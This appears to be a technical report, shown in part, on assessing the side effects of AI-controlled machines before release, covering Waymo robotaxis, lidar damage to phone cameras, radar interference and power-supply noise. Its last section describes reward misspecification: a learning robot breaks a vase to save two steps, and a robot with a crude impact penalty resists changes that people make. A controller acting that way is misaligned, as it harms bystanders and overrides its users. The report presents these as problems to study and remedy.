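# Assessing the Side Effects of AI-Controlled Machines on Their Surroundings Before Release

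## What counts as a side effect of an AI-controlled machine

In the summer of 2024, driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo honked at one another at four in the morning while waiting between trips in a San Francisco parking lot, waking people in the apartment building next door. The horns worked properly. Waymo had recently added a feature that sounds the horn when another car reverses too close, and the company conceded in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* that it had not anticipated how often this would happen in its own lots.

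Driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones, warehouse vehicles and robot vacuum cleaners are all machines whose movements are controlled by software. Researchers often call them "embodied AI", which Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede in *Embodied AI* is partly a marketing term. Such a machine can do its own job well and still harm the people, equipment or services around it. Makers who assess side effects before release try to find such harm while they can still change the design. In San Francisco, neighbours discovered one such side effect, honking by Waymo's driverless taxis, after the cars were already in use. The honking began on 28 July and continued after at least two software updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. One resident, who otherwise liked the cars, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb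 peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that there was nobody in the parking lot to talk to.

### Basic terms

A side effect is a change to people, equipment, services or places around a machine that is not part of its task and that its designers did not intend. It need not be harmful. The textbook chapter *Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but may be unable to avoid running over ants when it works outdoors. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) covers only undesired effects and excludes system failures and deliberate attacks. This report's definition is wider and includes harm from broken parts. It still excludes attacks, because they belong to security. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), safety engineering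 is concerned with whether a system will harm its environment, with or without an adversary.

A machine's surroundings are everything its operation can affect other than the machine itself and its task. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) says engineers should first list what needs protecting and should not filter the list at that stage. Its example entries include bystanders, limbs, eyesight, stored goods, soil and water. For a robot in a fleet, the surroundings also include the other robots.

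A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's actions and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data.

A hazard is a state of the machine that, together with certain conditions around it, can lead to harm. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives a stricter definition that specifies worst-case conditions. In an example from Odinokov and Yavorskiy, a humanoid robot in a kindergarten sets a can down two centimetres from the edge of a table, and the can falls when a child runs past and bumps the table. The hazard is the can near the edge. Engineers keep the hazard apart from the harm because a designer can control where the robot puts the can but not what the child does. The kindergarten's rule is to keep objects ten centimetres from the edge.

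Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability, most simply by multiplying the two. Lost sleep is a mild harm that was almost certain beside that parking lot, while a car running down a pedestrian is a severe but rare one. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that developers generally design and test for catastrophes. Effects of moderate severity are more common but get less attention, partly because nobody withdraws a product over them.

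Operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds and situations for which a maker designs a machine and an authority approves it. The vehicle industry calls them the operational design domain. A situation can fall within these conditions without anyone having examined it, and a parking lot full of a company's own cars is a likely example.

A fallback stop is the state, usually standing still, that a machine enters when it cannot continue safely. Vehicle engineers call it a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip, for example after a mechanical breakdown or leaving its operating conditions. The vehicle may stop in an awkward place. According to a summary by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, guidance for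 the new United Nations rules on automated driving lists the traffic lane as a possible stopping place, along with the road shoulder and the nearest parking spot.

### Three causes of harm

Sometimes a part breaks. A brake actuator overheats, or a sensor fails and feeds the controller a false reading, and the machine hits something.

Sometimes every part of a system works but its design is not good enough for the situation, which engineers call a functional insufficiency. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it had classified the hair as dust. They also describe driverless cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The cars' software could not represent that the birds would move if a car edged forward, and the developers later added this.

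Two systems can each work as designed and still cause harm when they interact. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company on the coast of Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Drivers switch their engines off on car ferries, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. No component of the cars had failed, but nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

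A test that checks only whether the machine does its job will catch the overheated brake, because a broken brake departs from its specification. The anti-theft device would have passed such a test. A tester who moves a parked car and sees it disable itself records a success, and without a test on a ferry would not discover that the same behaviour strands ferries. Functional insufficiencies get through for a related reason, since a tester can only try the situations on a list. If a vacuum cleaner is tested only on floors where nobody sleeps, the tests won't show what it does to someone sleeping on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a side effect that stops a machine from finishing its task is relatively easy to notice, while one that doesn't affect the task is typically hard to identify at design time.

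Written rules can have the same gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a drafting proposal for the UN rules, notes that makers would have to report a vehicle that fails to reach its fallback stop when it needs to, but not one that stops in an unsafe place. The reporting duty covers whether the manoeuvre succeeded, but not how it affected anyone stuck behind the car.

### Four routes into the surroundings

Whatever the cause, a machine affects what is around it in one of four ways, and often in several at once.

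- It emits energy. An emission is unwanted or incidental radio, light, sound or electrical noise. In Santa Monica, residents complained about noise and activity at Waymo's charging sites, and a judge restricted overnight operations while the legal dispute continued, as IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* reports.
- It moves or touches objects. A driverless car that does not slow down for a puddle throws the water over pedestrians, in an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues.
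- It occupies space. Waymo cars waiting for ride requests took the kerb in front of one Los Angeles man's house for weeks, until he had called the company often enough that it sent them elsewhere; he told the story in FOX 11's *Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic*. He then noticed them parking a few blocks away.
- It provokes reactions in people and in other machines. In a survey that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, 72.3% of pedestrians hesitated on seeing an automated vehicle, 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from one, and 78.1% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down.

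Survey answers of this kind are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, and people may well grow used to the vehicles. Still, a driver who changes lanes to avoid a robot car can hit a third vehicle without the robot car touching anything, and that crash would not appear in a record of the robot car's own collisions. The honking in San Francisco combined several routes, because one car's movement through shared space, in this case reversing, set off another car's horn, and the sound reached people who had no dealings with either car.

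### What a learned controller adds

A machine can have side effects without using machine learning. Everything in the ferry story could have happened without it, and Waymo said it had "introduced" its horn feature, which makes the feature sound more like a rule an engineer wrote than a product of training. But learning makes three existing difficulties worse.

Parts of an AI-controlled machine's behaviour are not written down in any document. When a reviewer suspects a written rule, they can look it up and ask where else its condition might hold, such as on a ferry. Training instead produces a large set of numbers that together produce the behaviour, so a reviewer mostly has to run the system to find out what it does. The behaviour also depends on the goal the designers set. If that goal leaves out the surroundings, a harmful action can be the best way to achieve it.

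Developers give learned controllers to machines that work in places too varied for a complete set of rules, and the same variety makes it impossible to write a complete list of tests. *Social Impact* remarks that a robot can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to specify them all for each task. Training data don't solve this problem, because the machines are used in places that differ from those where the data were collected. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the trouble with the vacuum cleaner and the sleeping woman's hair emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. Training in simulation adds a mismatch between the simulation and the real world, known as the "reality gap", which Perlo and colleagues discuss.

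A fleet runs the same software in every car, so unlike one human driver's mistake, a misreading of a parking sign recurs across the fleet wherever the same kind of sign stands. In Austin, Waymo's cars received $9,325 in parking fines, including fines for 64 tow-away zone violations (Popa, 2026, *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*).

Copying one controller into many vehicles makes their errors more likely to coincide. In a simplified example, 100 vehicles each meet a situation that leads to an error with a probability of 1%. If 100 human drivers err independently, one of them errs on average, and seldom more than three or four do. If 100 identical controllers meet the identical situation, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 err together and a 99% chance that none does. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the number of errors varies, is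 about 1 vehicle for the human drivers and about 10 for the copies. For a fleet of N vehicles, it is √N times as large for the copies as for the human drivers. Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, because no two cars receive exactly the same sensor data. But dozens of badly stopped cars disrupt a street far more than one does, and this is the outcome that matters most to the neighbours. An average error rate measured on single vehicles can look acceptable because it doesn't show how likely vehicles are to fail together. An advantage of copying is that one correction can repair every vehicle.

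### Deterministic and emergent harm

Odinokov and Yavorskiy divide the harm that robots do into deterministic and emergent harm. Deterministic harm follows a traceable chain of cause and effect and is usually reproducible, so developers can often anticipate it through rigorous testing before deployment. Their examples are a robot arm that exceeds its joint limits and crushes an object, and a software defect that triggers an unintended motion. Emergent harm arises from interactions among many machines, or between machines and an uncontrolled environment, even though each robot may be working exactly as designed. Their examples are warehouse robots that each behave correctly but together deadlock, delivery robots that change how pedestrians move through a city, and farm robots that maximise yield while the soil loses biodiversity.

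The distinction is useful for planning tests. An engineer can reproduce the arm's fault with one arm on a bench, but reproducing a deadlock takes several robots and a realistic floor plan. Odinokov and Yavorskiy therefore recommend testing for emergent harm by simulating many machines at once, across thousands of warehouse layouts if necessary. Their own worked example, the kindergarten robot, involves only a single machine with one rule about table edges.

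The division works less well for sorting actual incidents because it rests on two questions that can have different answers: whether someone can trace the cause, and whether a component failed. On the ferries nothing failed, which points to emergent harm, yet anyone can trace the chain in three steps and reproduce it on the next crossing. A 2026 pile-up in Chicago, in which delivery robots from the company Coco clustered on a pavement and blocked it, is hard to classify for the opposite reason. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) gives Coco's explanation that a single deployment error made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. Dir.bg's *Дузина роботи блокираха тротоар в Чикаго след необичаен технически проблем*, a Bulgarian account, puts the number at about a dozen and adds Coco's statement that its robots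 are not designed to operate this way and were moving again within minutes. The incident had one traceable error, as in deterministic harm, but no robot could have caused the blockage alone.

Safety theorists would object to the division on other grounds. Leveson and Thomas treat safety itself as an emergent property, one that arises from how parts interact and can't be determined by examining each part alone, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same view to AI systems. On this account, even an overheated brake harms someone only in combination with a slope, a load and a person in the way, so "emergent" no longer identifies a separate class of harm. The terms are also used inconsistently. Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect deterministic if it always occurs when its preconditions hold, and probabilistic if it occurs with some probability, as when a robot scratches the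 wall in 20% of its slips. The slip has a fully traceable cause, so the scratch would count as deterministic harm in the 2026 scheme but as a probabilistic side effect in the older one.

Despite these objections, testers still need to work out what a test must include for the harm to appear: one machine, several machines, bystanders, other people's equipment, or a particular place.

### From analysis to approval

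Work before release generally moves from analysis on paper to trials in real surroundings. Engineers first analyse hazards, for instance with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for them in the commands and feedback between controllers and what they control. Laboratories measure a machine's emissions and its immunity, the level of outside disturbance it withstands while still working as specified. Simulation comes next, followed by trials on closed tracks and then in real surroundings, together with checks of the site where the machine will operate. The maker assembles the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets legal requirements before sale. The rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum approved in June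 2026 contain much of this sequence. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) lists audited safety management, simulation, track tests and real-world trials, followed by continuous monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

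## How machines interfere with other equipment through radio, light, sound and power

A machine's emissions reach equipment as well as people. Engineers describe interference in terms of a source that produces energy, a path that carries it, and a victim, which is the device it disturbs. When a delivery robot passes a patient monitor in a hospital corridor, the source may be the robot's motor drive. The path is the air between them or a shared mains circuit, and the victim is the monitor's amplifier, which is built to pick up heartbeat signals of about a millivolt.

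Interference needs a source, a path and a victim, so removing any one of them stops it. The engineer can soften the motor's switching, shield a cable or send the robot down another corridor, and the hospital can buy a monitor with better immunity. The robot's maker controls the source and a small part of the path. The victim usually belongs to somebody else, and the maker may not know it exists. A device can also be both source and victim, as car radars are.

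### Radio and electrical noise

A robot's battery supplies direct current, which the motor drive chops into pulses, usually thousands or tens of thousands per second. The width of the pulses sets the motor's current. Their sharp edges contain frequencies much higher than the switching rate. For an edge that takes a time t to rise, the spectrum begins to fall off steeply only above 1/(π·t), which is about 6 MHz for 50 nanoseconds. A drive that switches 20,000 times a second can therefore disturb a radio receiver tuned to a frequency 300 times higher, and a long motor cable can act as an antenna. Power converters, which step the battery's voltage down for sensors and computers, produce noise in the same way, and processors emit noise at the harmonics of their clock frequencies.

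Wi-Fi modules, mobile links and radars transmit on purpose, and their fields are easier to predict. Suppose a transmitter of power P feeds an antenna of gain G, the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in its main direction. At distance d the power per unit area is P·G/(4πd²). In free space the same quantity equals E²/(120π), where E is the field strength in volts per metre. Setting the two equal gives

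E = √(30·P·G) / d

A robot with a 0.1 W transmitter, typical of Wi-Fi, and unit antenna gain produces an electric field of about 1.7 V/m at one metre. The international standard for interference with medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-2, sets a basic immunity level of 3 V/m for devices in hospitals and 10 V/m for devices in homes, with higher levels at the frequencies of common radio services. The robot's field reaches the basic hospital level at 58 cm and the home level at 17 cm. A device may still work in a field above its immunity level, but nobody has shown that it does.

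The formula holds only in the far field, beyond roughly a sixth of a wavelength from a small antenna. At Wi-Fi's 2.4 GHz, that distance is 2 cm. At 1 MHz, where motor noise is strong, it is nearly 50 metres, so almost everything near the robot is too close for the formula to apply. The field there depends on how the cables run, and engineers have to measure it. Reflections from metal walls can also strengthen the field in one spot and cancel it in another.

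Some equipment needs far more distance from a source of interference than a monitor does. CEPT, the association of European postal and telecommunications administrations, studied car radars in the 77–81 GHz band and arrived at exclusion zones of up to about 50 km around two radio telescopes, NOEMA in the French Alps and SRT in Sardinia.

### The Volvo EX90 and phone cameras

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Volvo's electric EX90 carried one above the windscreen. In a video that spread in May 2025, a Reddit user called Jeguetelli filmed the car with a phone and zoomed in on the lidar. PetaPixel's *Lidar Lasers on Volvo SUV Fries Smartphone Camera Sensor* identifies the phone as an iPhone 16 Pro Max. Coloured specks, caused by destroyed pixels in the camera's sensor, appeared on the screen and left a trail as the picture moved. *Volvo EX90’s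 Lidar Sensor Will Fry Your Phone’s Camera* (Ismail, 2025) explains that the specks vanished when the user zoomed out because the phone had switched to a second camera with its own, undamaged sensor.

The Autopian's *Warning* mentions earlier reports from a journalist, William Cha, who wrote in January 2025 that the EX90 had ruined his iPhone's camera, and from a YouTuber whose camera had similar damage from a lidar that may also have been an EX90's. At the CES technology show in 2019, a photographer and robocar developer found his camera's sensor damaged after he photographed a demonstration car with a lidar from AEye. AEye suspected that he had held the camera right up to the lidar. According to *Longwave LIDAR burns out camera sensor*, he took the pictures in question from a reasonable distance but did go close at other moments.

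Volvo knew about the effect. Its support page, *Lidar detection and limitations*, says "Do not point a camera directly at the lidar" and adds that the infrared light may damage certain cameras, including those in smartphones. Ismail notes that Volvo had published a warning before the video spread, but that it may reach only owners who read manuals, while anyone can walk past the car. When asked for advice, Volvo said close-ups were the problem and suggested filters or protective covers for the lens.

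In November 2025 Volvo removed the lidar from its cars, starting with the 2026 model year. It cited supply risk and its supplier Luminar's failure to meet contractual obligations (Ismail, 2025, *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models*). Volvo later agreed to pay 18,000 kroner (about US$1,900) to each Norwegian owner of a lidar-equipped EX90 or ES90 for the abandoned functions, according to AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop*. Neither announcement involved cameras.

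### Why an eye-safe beam can damage an image sensor

The EX90's laser works at 1550 nanometres, in the infrared. Water absorbs this light over 100 times more strongly than light at 905 nanometres, the wavelength most lidars on the market used when *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) appeared. The front of the eye is largely water, so it absorbs much of the beam before the light reaches the retina. Eye-safety rules therefore permit more power at 1550 nanometres, and lidar makers use the extra power to increase range.

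A camera lens is made of glass and lets much more of this light through to the sensor, focused. If the beam fills an aperture of diameter D and the lens gathers it into a spot of diameter s, the power per unit area rises by the ratio of the two areas:

concentration = (D/s)²

For a 5 mm aperture and a 10 µm spot, the factor is 500², or 250,000, ignoring losses in the glass. The spot size is realistic, since diffraction alone spreads 1550-nanometre light to about 10 µm behind an f/2.8 lens. With a 1 mm aperture and the same spot, the factor drops to 10,000. This may partly explain why wide-angle cameras, which tend to have small apertures, fare better than telephoto ones.

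Laboratories have measured how much light damages a camera sensor, though mostly with other lasers. In *Laser-induced damage threshold of camera sensors and micro-optoelectromechanical systems*, Schwarz, Ritt and colleagues (2017) fired single 10-nanosecond pulses of green light at cameras, moving to a fresh patch of sensor after each shot. The damage threshold was about 0.076 joules per square centimetre for a monochrome CMOS sensor, the general type that phones use, and 0.035 for a colour one. They suspect that damage in colour cameras begins in the filter layer above the pixels. Stronger pulses disabled whole rows and columns. Under a continuous green beam, the monochrome sensor failed at 85 kilowatts per square centimetre after a quarter of a second and at 49 kilowatts per square centimetre after ten seconds. If a lens concentrates light 250,000 times, the colour sensor's pulse threshold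 corresponds to 0.14 microjoules per square centimetre at the front of the lens.

That figure can't be applied directly to the Volvo. Silicon absorbs green light readily, but a photon at 1550 nanometres has too little energy to free an electron in silicon. Two photons must arrive almost together, and Blommaert, Meynants and colleagues, in *Two-photon absorption in CMOS image sensors*, needed 66 milliwatts of extremely short pulses focused on one pixel before their sensor registered anything. A silicon sensor may therefore withstand more light at 1550 nanometres than in green, and the heat that destroys it may arise in the wiring or coatings rather than the silicon. Heating is a plausible mechanism because Burgess, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Modelled and experimental laser-induced sensor damage thresholds to continuous wave infrared sources*, found that a simple thermal model closely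 matched the infrared damage they measured for exposures from microseconds upwards. Westgate and James (2022), in *Visible-Band Nanosecond Pulsed Laser Damage Thresholds of Silicon 2D Imaging Arrays*, included back-illuminated sensors, the design common in phones, but used visible light. None of these experiments tested a phone camera with nanosecond pulses at 1550 nanometres.

Damage in ordinary use is probably rare. Kelley Blue Book's *Volvo EX90 Sensors Can Fry Your Phone Camera (It’s Not Likely)* argues that few people will film a lidar up close through a telephoto lens. Distance reduces the risk because the beam spreads. Near the car, most of the narrow beam can enter the aperture, but once the beam is wider than the lens, the power entering falls with the square of the distance. The Autopian also expects that a lidar able to harm cameras from far away would breach the eye-safety limits.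 This is less convincing, because those limits are based on what the eye absorbs, and a large telephoto lens gathers far more light than the 5 mm aperture in the example.

Ismail wrote that wide-angle lenses are "presumably" why lidar does not pose the same threat to other cars' cameras. Kelley Blue Book repeats this explanation as fact, and neither cites a measurement. Ismail also calls the risk inherent in lidar and unrelated to Volvo's version. That seems too broad, because wavelength and permitted power differ between designs, and both the EX90 and the AEye lidar used long-wave light.

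### Radar against radar

Most car radars send out chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily over some microseconds. An echo arrives late, so its frequency is lower than the one the radar is transmitting at that moment, and the difference gives the distance. The receiver can also pick up another car's radar in the same band. That signal can be much stronger than an echo because it travels only one way, while an echo spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back.

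For transmit power P, antenna gains Gt and Gr and wavelength λ, the power received directly from a radar at distance R is

P_direct = P·Gt·Gr·λ² / ((4π)²·R²)

while the echo from a target at the same distance is

P_echo = P·Gt·Gr·λ²·σ / ((4π)³·R⁴)

Here σ is the target's radar cross-section, the area of an idealised reflector that would return the same echo. Dividing the first by the second leaves

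P_direct / P_echo = 4πR² / σ

A car has a cross-section of around 10 m². At 50 metres the ratio is about 3,100, or 35 decibels (dB), where each 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. At 100 metres it is 41 dB. The calculation assumes that the antennas point at each other and that the foreign signal always falls inside the receiver's band, which is seldom the case in real traffic.

The effect of the interference depends on how similar the two radars are. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (Aydogdu, Carvajal and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two extremes. If the other radar's chirp rises in frequency at the same rate, the lag between the two signals stays constant, as it does for an echo, and the radar reports a ghost target where there is nothing. If it rises at a different rate, its energy spreads across all distances and raises the background noise, which hides pedestrians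 and cyclists first because they reflect weakly.

Buller, Garbarino and colleagues simulated how radar interference could affect a collision warning in *Estimating Expected Levels of Mutual Interference in Automotive Radar and Simulating System*. A car at 80 km/h approached another that was 200 metres ahead and moving at 20 km/h, while oncoming cars with radars passed every 15 metres on average. The radar tracked the slower car steadily from 196 metres without interference, but only from 21 metres with it, about 1.3 seconds before the collision. The team stresses that it modelled a generic radar, and the simulation included no countermeasures, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

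Measurements are milder but still substantial. Engineers at General Motors, Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, exposed radars to up to 30 others, first in a chamber that absorbs reflections and then outdoors. In the chamber, two radars under the same conditions gave these results:

| Active interferers | Rise in noise, radar A | Loss of signal-to-noise ratio, radar B |
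|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 dB | 1 dB |
| 15 | 5 dB | 2.5 dB |
| 30 | 8 dB | 4 dB |

A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so range shrinks only with the fourth root of the noise. Outdoors, 15 interferers raised radar A's noise by 6.5 dB, which cuts its range by 31%. Radar B did worse outdoors than in the chamber, with its range falling from 200 to 80 metres. The first 20 interferers in that trial used various waveforms, and the signal dropped sharply when the team switched on the last ten, whose waveforms resembled radar B's. A third radar, C, reported false targets but did not lose real ones. Its detection threshold was fixed, so the raised noise crossed it, whereas radar B's threshold rose with the noise and hid weak targets. In the same traffic, a car with radar C could therefore brake for nothing, while a car with radar B could brake late.

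The trial's interferers were weak radars placed 5 to 15 metres away outdoors to stand in for strong ones at 55 to 165 metres, so it did not reproduce how real traffic blocks signals. This matters because in Longman and colleagues' highway simulations, 33 of 143 vehicles had a clear line of sight to the test car, but only 23 of 334 did in denser traffic, where detection was better. For a front radar, *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) counts more than 20 potential interferers in the worst case and almost never fewer than two.

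Drivers rarely notice radar interference today. Aydogdu and colleagues observed in 2019 that manufacturers kept improving their radars, which can repair chirps that interference occasionally corrupts. In 2026, Longman and colleagues still called interference levels manageable, but they attributed this to the small share of vehicles with radar, and that share is growing.

### Countermeasures for radar

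Longman and colleagues compared four countermeasures in simulation. Random delays between chirps hardly helped, because the simulated radars already differed from one another. Antennas can also be given different polarisations, so that each receives mainly waves oscillating in its own direction. This reduces interference by about 15 dB, but works less well once walls have reflected the signal. Reserving separate frequencies for radars in different positions on the car did better, until most vehicles had several radars. Only time-frequency coding, which gives each radar its own slots in time and frequency, kept detection high in dense traffic. It needs a common clock, such as one from navigation satellites.

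Competing manufacturers would have to agree on such a scheme. Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar*, therefore studied two methods that each radar can use alone. In the first, the radar measures incoming power during the pause between two bursts of chirps and jumps to a random new frequency if the power exceeds a threshold. In the second, it counts corrupted chirps during its own burst and jumps if there are too many. They simulated a congested highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre and five radars on each vehicle. Measuring in the pauses was more robust when the radars had plenty of bandwidth, but counting corrupted chirps worked better when bandwidth was scarce. The simulated radars operated at 140 GHz, a band still under study for cars, although the team expects similar trends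 in other bands.

How much a radar interferes with other equipment also depends on how its beam moves. For scanning radars fixed beside the road, CEPT counts the scanning itself as mitigation, because the beam reaches any given point for at most 1.25 milliseconds in every 250.

### Lidar crosstalk, sound and the power supply

Lidars can pick up each other's pulses, either directly or after a reflection. *Robo3D* (2023), a robustness benchmark for perception software, describes the typical result as stray points midway between the sensors. *ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) describes a test in which researchers ran several lidars on one robot, first one at a time and then together. Two models produced stray points behind a wall or below the floor. Real objects remained visible, and the team thought filtering would remove the stray points.

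Learned detection software may not filter out crosstalk so well. *SSCATeR* (2025), which uses lidar to find drones in flight, attributes 20 of 106 false detections by one neural network and 33 of 332 by another to crosstalk. These counts are approximate because the researchers judged the cause by looking at the detections. Direct crosstalk created far more stray points than reflected pulses did, but the two caused about the same number of errors. The researchers think this is because the direct points were much brighter than the drone points in the training data, while the reflected ones were similar in brightness to a drone's.

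Ultrasonic distance sensors have a similar weakness. They time an echo, so a pulse from a neighbouring robot that arrives six milliseconds after a sensor's own pulse looks like an obstacle one metre away. Sound can also disturb devices that aren't designed to detect it. In 2015, Yunmok Son and colleagues at the Korean institute KAIST reported playing tones below 30 kHz to 15 types of vibrating gyroscope, the chips that drones use to sense rotation. Seven types resonated and gave false readings, some at audible frequencies and some at ultrasonic ones. One of two test drones lost control in all 20 trials. The team was studying deliberate attacks, in which a loudspeaker is tuned to the gyroscope's resonant frequency. A passing machine would have to produce that frequency by chance.

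Audible noise mostly affects people, and loudness alone does not predict how much it bothers them. In a NASA listening test that Andrew Christian and Randolph Cabell reported in 2017, 38 people rated recordings of small drones as more annoying than recordings of road vehicles at the same sound level.

Machines disturb the power supply when they charge. If a charger draws 16 amperes through wiring with a resistance of 0.4 ohms, the voltage for everything else on that circuit drops by 6.4 volts, nearly 3% of a 230-volt supply, and lamps may flicker each time the charger switches on. Electronics that draw current in steep pulses can also make electricity meters misread. In 2016 Frank Leferink and colleagues at the University of Twente connected nine household meters to loads such as dimmed energy-saving lamps. The worst readings were 32% too low and 582% too high. A robot's charger or motor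 drive can draw similar pulses if it is poorly filtered.

### What software changes

Hardware limits how much a machine can emit, but software largely determines what it emits and when. In the first method that Miccoli and colleagues tested, the radar's behaviour depends on a single power threshold. At −25 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), the radar changed frequency only occasionally. They also tried −100 dBm, a threshold more than ten million times lower, which makes the radar react to very faint signals. A software update could change the threshold without anyone touching the car. Engineers can also train software to choose the frequency, as in *Decentralized Automotive Radar Spectrum Allocation to Avoid Mutual Interference Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The radar's emissions then depend partly on the traffic in which the software learned.

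Cars in a fleet with the same radar and software send the same chirps, and similar chirps interfere most. On a street where cars have different radars, interference would mainly raise a radar's noise. A depot full of identical cars is more likely to produce ghost targets, unless the software varies the chirps from car to car.

Software in the motor drive sets the switching rate. Raising it from 8 to 20 kHz moves the motor's whine to the upper edge of human hearing, so people nearby hear less of it. It also produces two and a half times as many switching edges per second and, if nothing else changes, strengthens the high radio harmonics by about 8 dB. The controller above the drive also has an effect, because motors draw current less evenly when it constantly corrects the machine's course than when it steers smoothly.

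Processors draw more current when they have more to compute. A robot that runs a neural network on every camera frame loads its power converters in bursts, perhaps 30 times a second. A larger network or a busier scene changes the pattern. Engineers who measure the robot while it idles on a bench could miss the noise these bursts cause.

All of these effects grow with the number of machines in one place. Unrelated signals add in power, so ten of the 0.1 W transmitters from the earlier example, all one metre from a monitor and sending at once, produce a combined field of about 5.5 V/m. This is well above the 3 V/m hospital level, although one transmitter alone stays within it. Wi-Fi devices on a shared channel take turns sending, which prevents most of this, but robots on different channels do not. Radar noise grows in the same way. In the chamber measurements by Longman and colleagues, converted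 from decibels, each interfering radar added between 0.14 and 0.18 times radar A's own noise, whether 5, 15 or 30 were running. The number of radars facing a car depends on traffic on a public road, but an operator's dispatch software controls it in the operator's own parking lot.

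## How a learned controller harms what its objective leaves out

Dispatch software that minimises the distance its cars drive empty may fill a parking lot with them, because its objective doesn't count the noise from their radars. Any controller that learns from a score can cause harm that the score leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way.

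### From a task score to a broken vase

The robot in the example learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the box and γ is 0.99. The straight path takes 10 steps and goes through the vase, while the detour takes 12.

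value of the straight path = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

value of the detour = 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

The robot takes the straight path. The vase appears in neither line, so saving even two steps is enough to make the robot choose that path. The robot doesn't seek out vases either, so it wouldn't break one standing against the far wall.

A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, and a penalty of 0.05 is ample here. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every such disruption. They expect unlisted changes to be bad on average because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them. They also see a reason to look for a general remedy, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different tasks but should both avoid knocking over furniture.

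### Kinds of side effect and their remedies

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort negative side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Range | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | a splash from a puddle; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signal |
| Reversibility | reversible or not | a mark on a wall, which someone can paint over; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | avoidable or not | a puddle on one road; puddles on every road to the destination |
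| Frequency | common or rare | a box that dirties rugs, which matters mostly in homes full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | certain or probabilistic | a slip that scratches the wall only some of the time |
| Observability | full, partial or none | a scratch that the robot detects without any information that it is unwanted |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or not | a car that stops for seagulls and stays there; a car that splashes people and arrives |

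These properties affect which remedy can work. In one approach, people give feedback on what the machine does, and the developers turn that feedback into a second objective. In a version described by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the task keeps priority, but the machine may give up a fixed amount of performance, called the slack. If the best route takes 100 seconds and the slack is 10, the machine can choose the least harmful route that takes at most 110 seconds. They consider this unsuitable for safety-critical effects, since the machine would choose a dangerous route of 110 seconds over a harmless one of 111. Feedback is also expensive to collect and can be late or biased.

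A stricter method starts by forbidding the machine to change any feature of its surroundings that people might want left alone. The machine looks for a plan that changes none of these features. If it finds none, it asks a person which ones it may change, and it stops work if it can't avoid a side effect the person hasn't allowed. Stopping may be right if the machine would otherwise break a vase, but it is excessive if the machine would only disturb a puddle.

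People can also change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by rolling up the rug before the robot pushes boxes across the room. This works even if the robot's software has no representation of rugs. It doesn't help where users can't rearrange the place, such as on a public street, or where the maker often updates the controller, because each update may require a new arrangement.

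All of these remedies work only if someone already suspects the effect or is present to complain about it. An impact penalty is meant to work without a list of things to protect, which would make it especially useful before release.

### A worked impact penalty

The simplest impact penalty measures how much the surroundings differ from their initial state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including those that people make.

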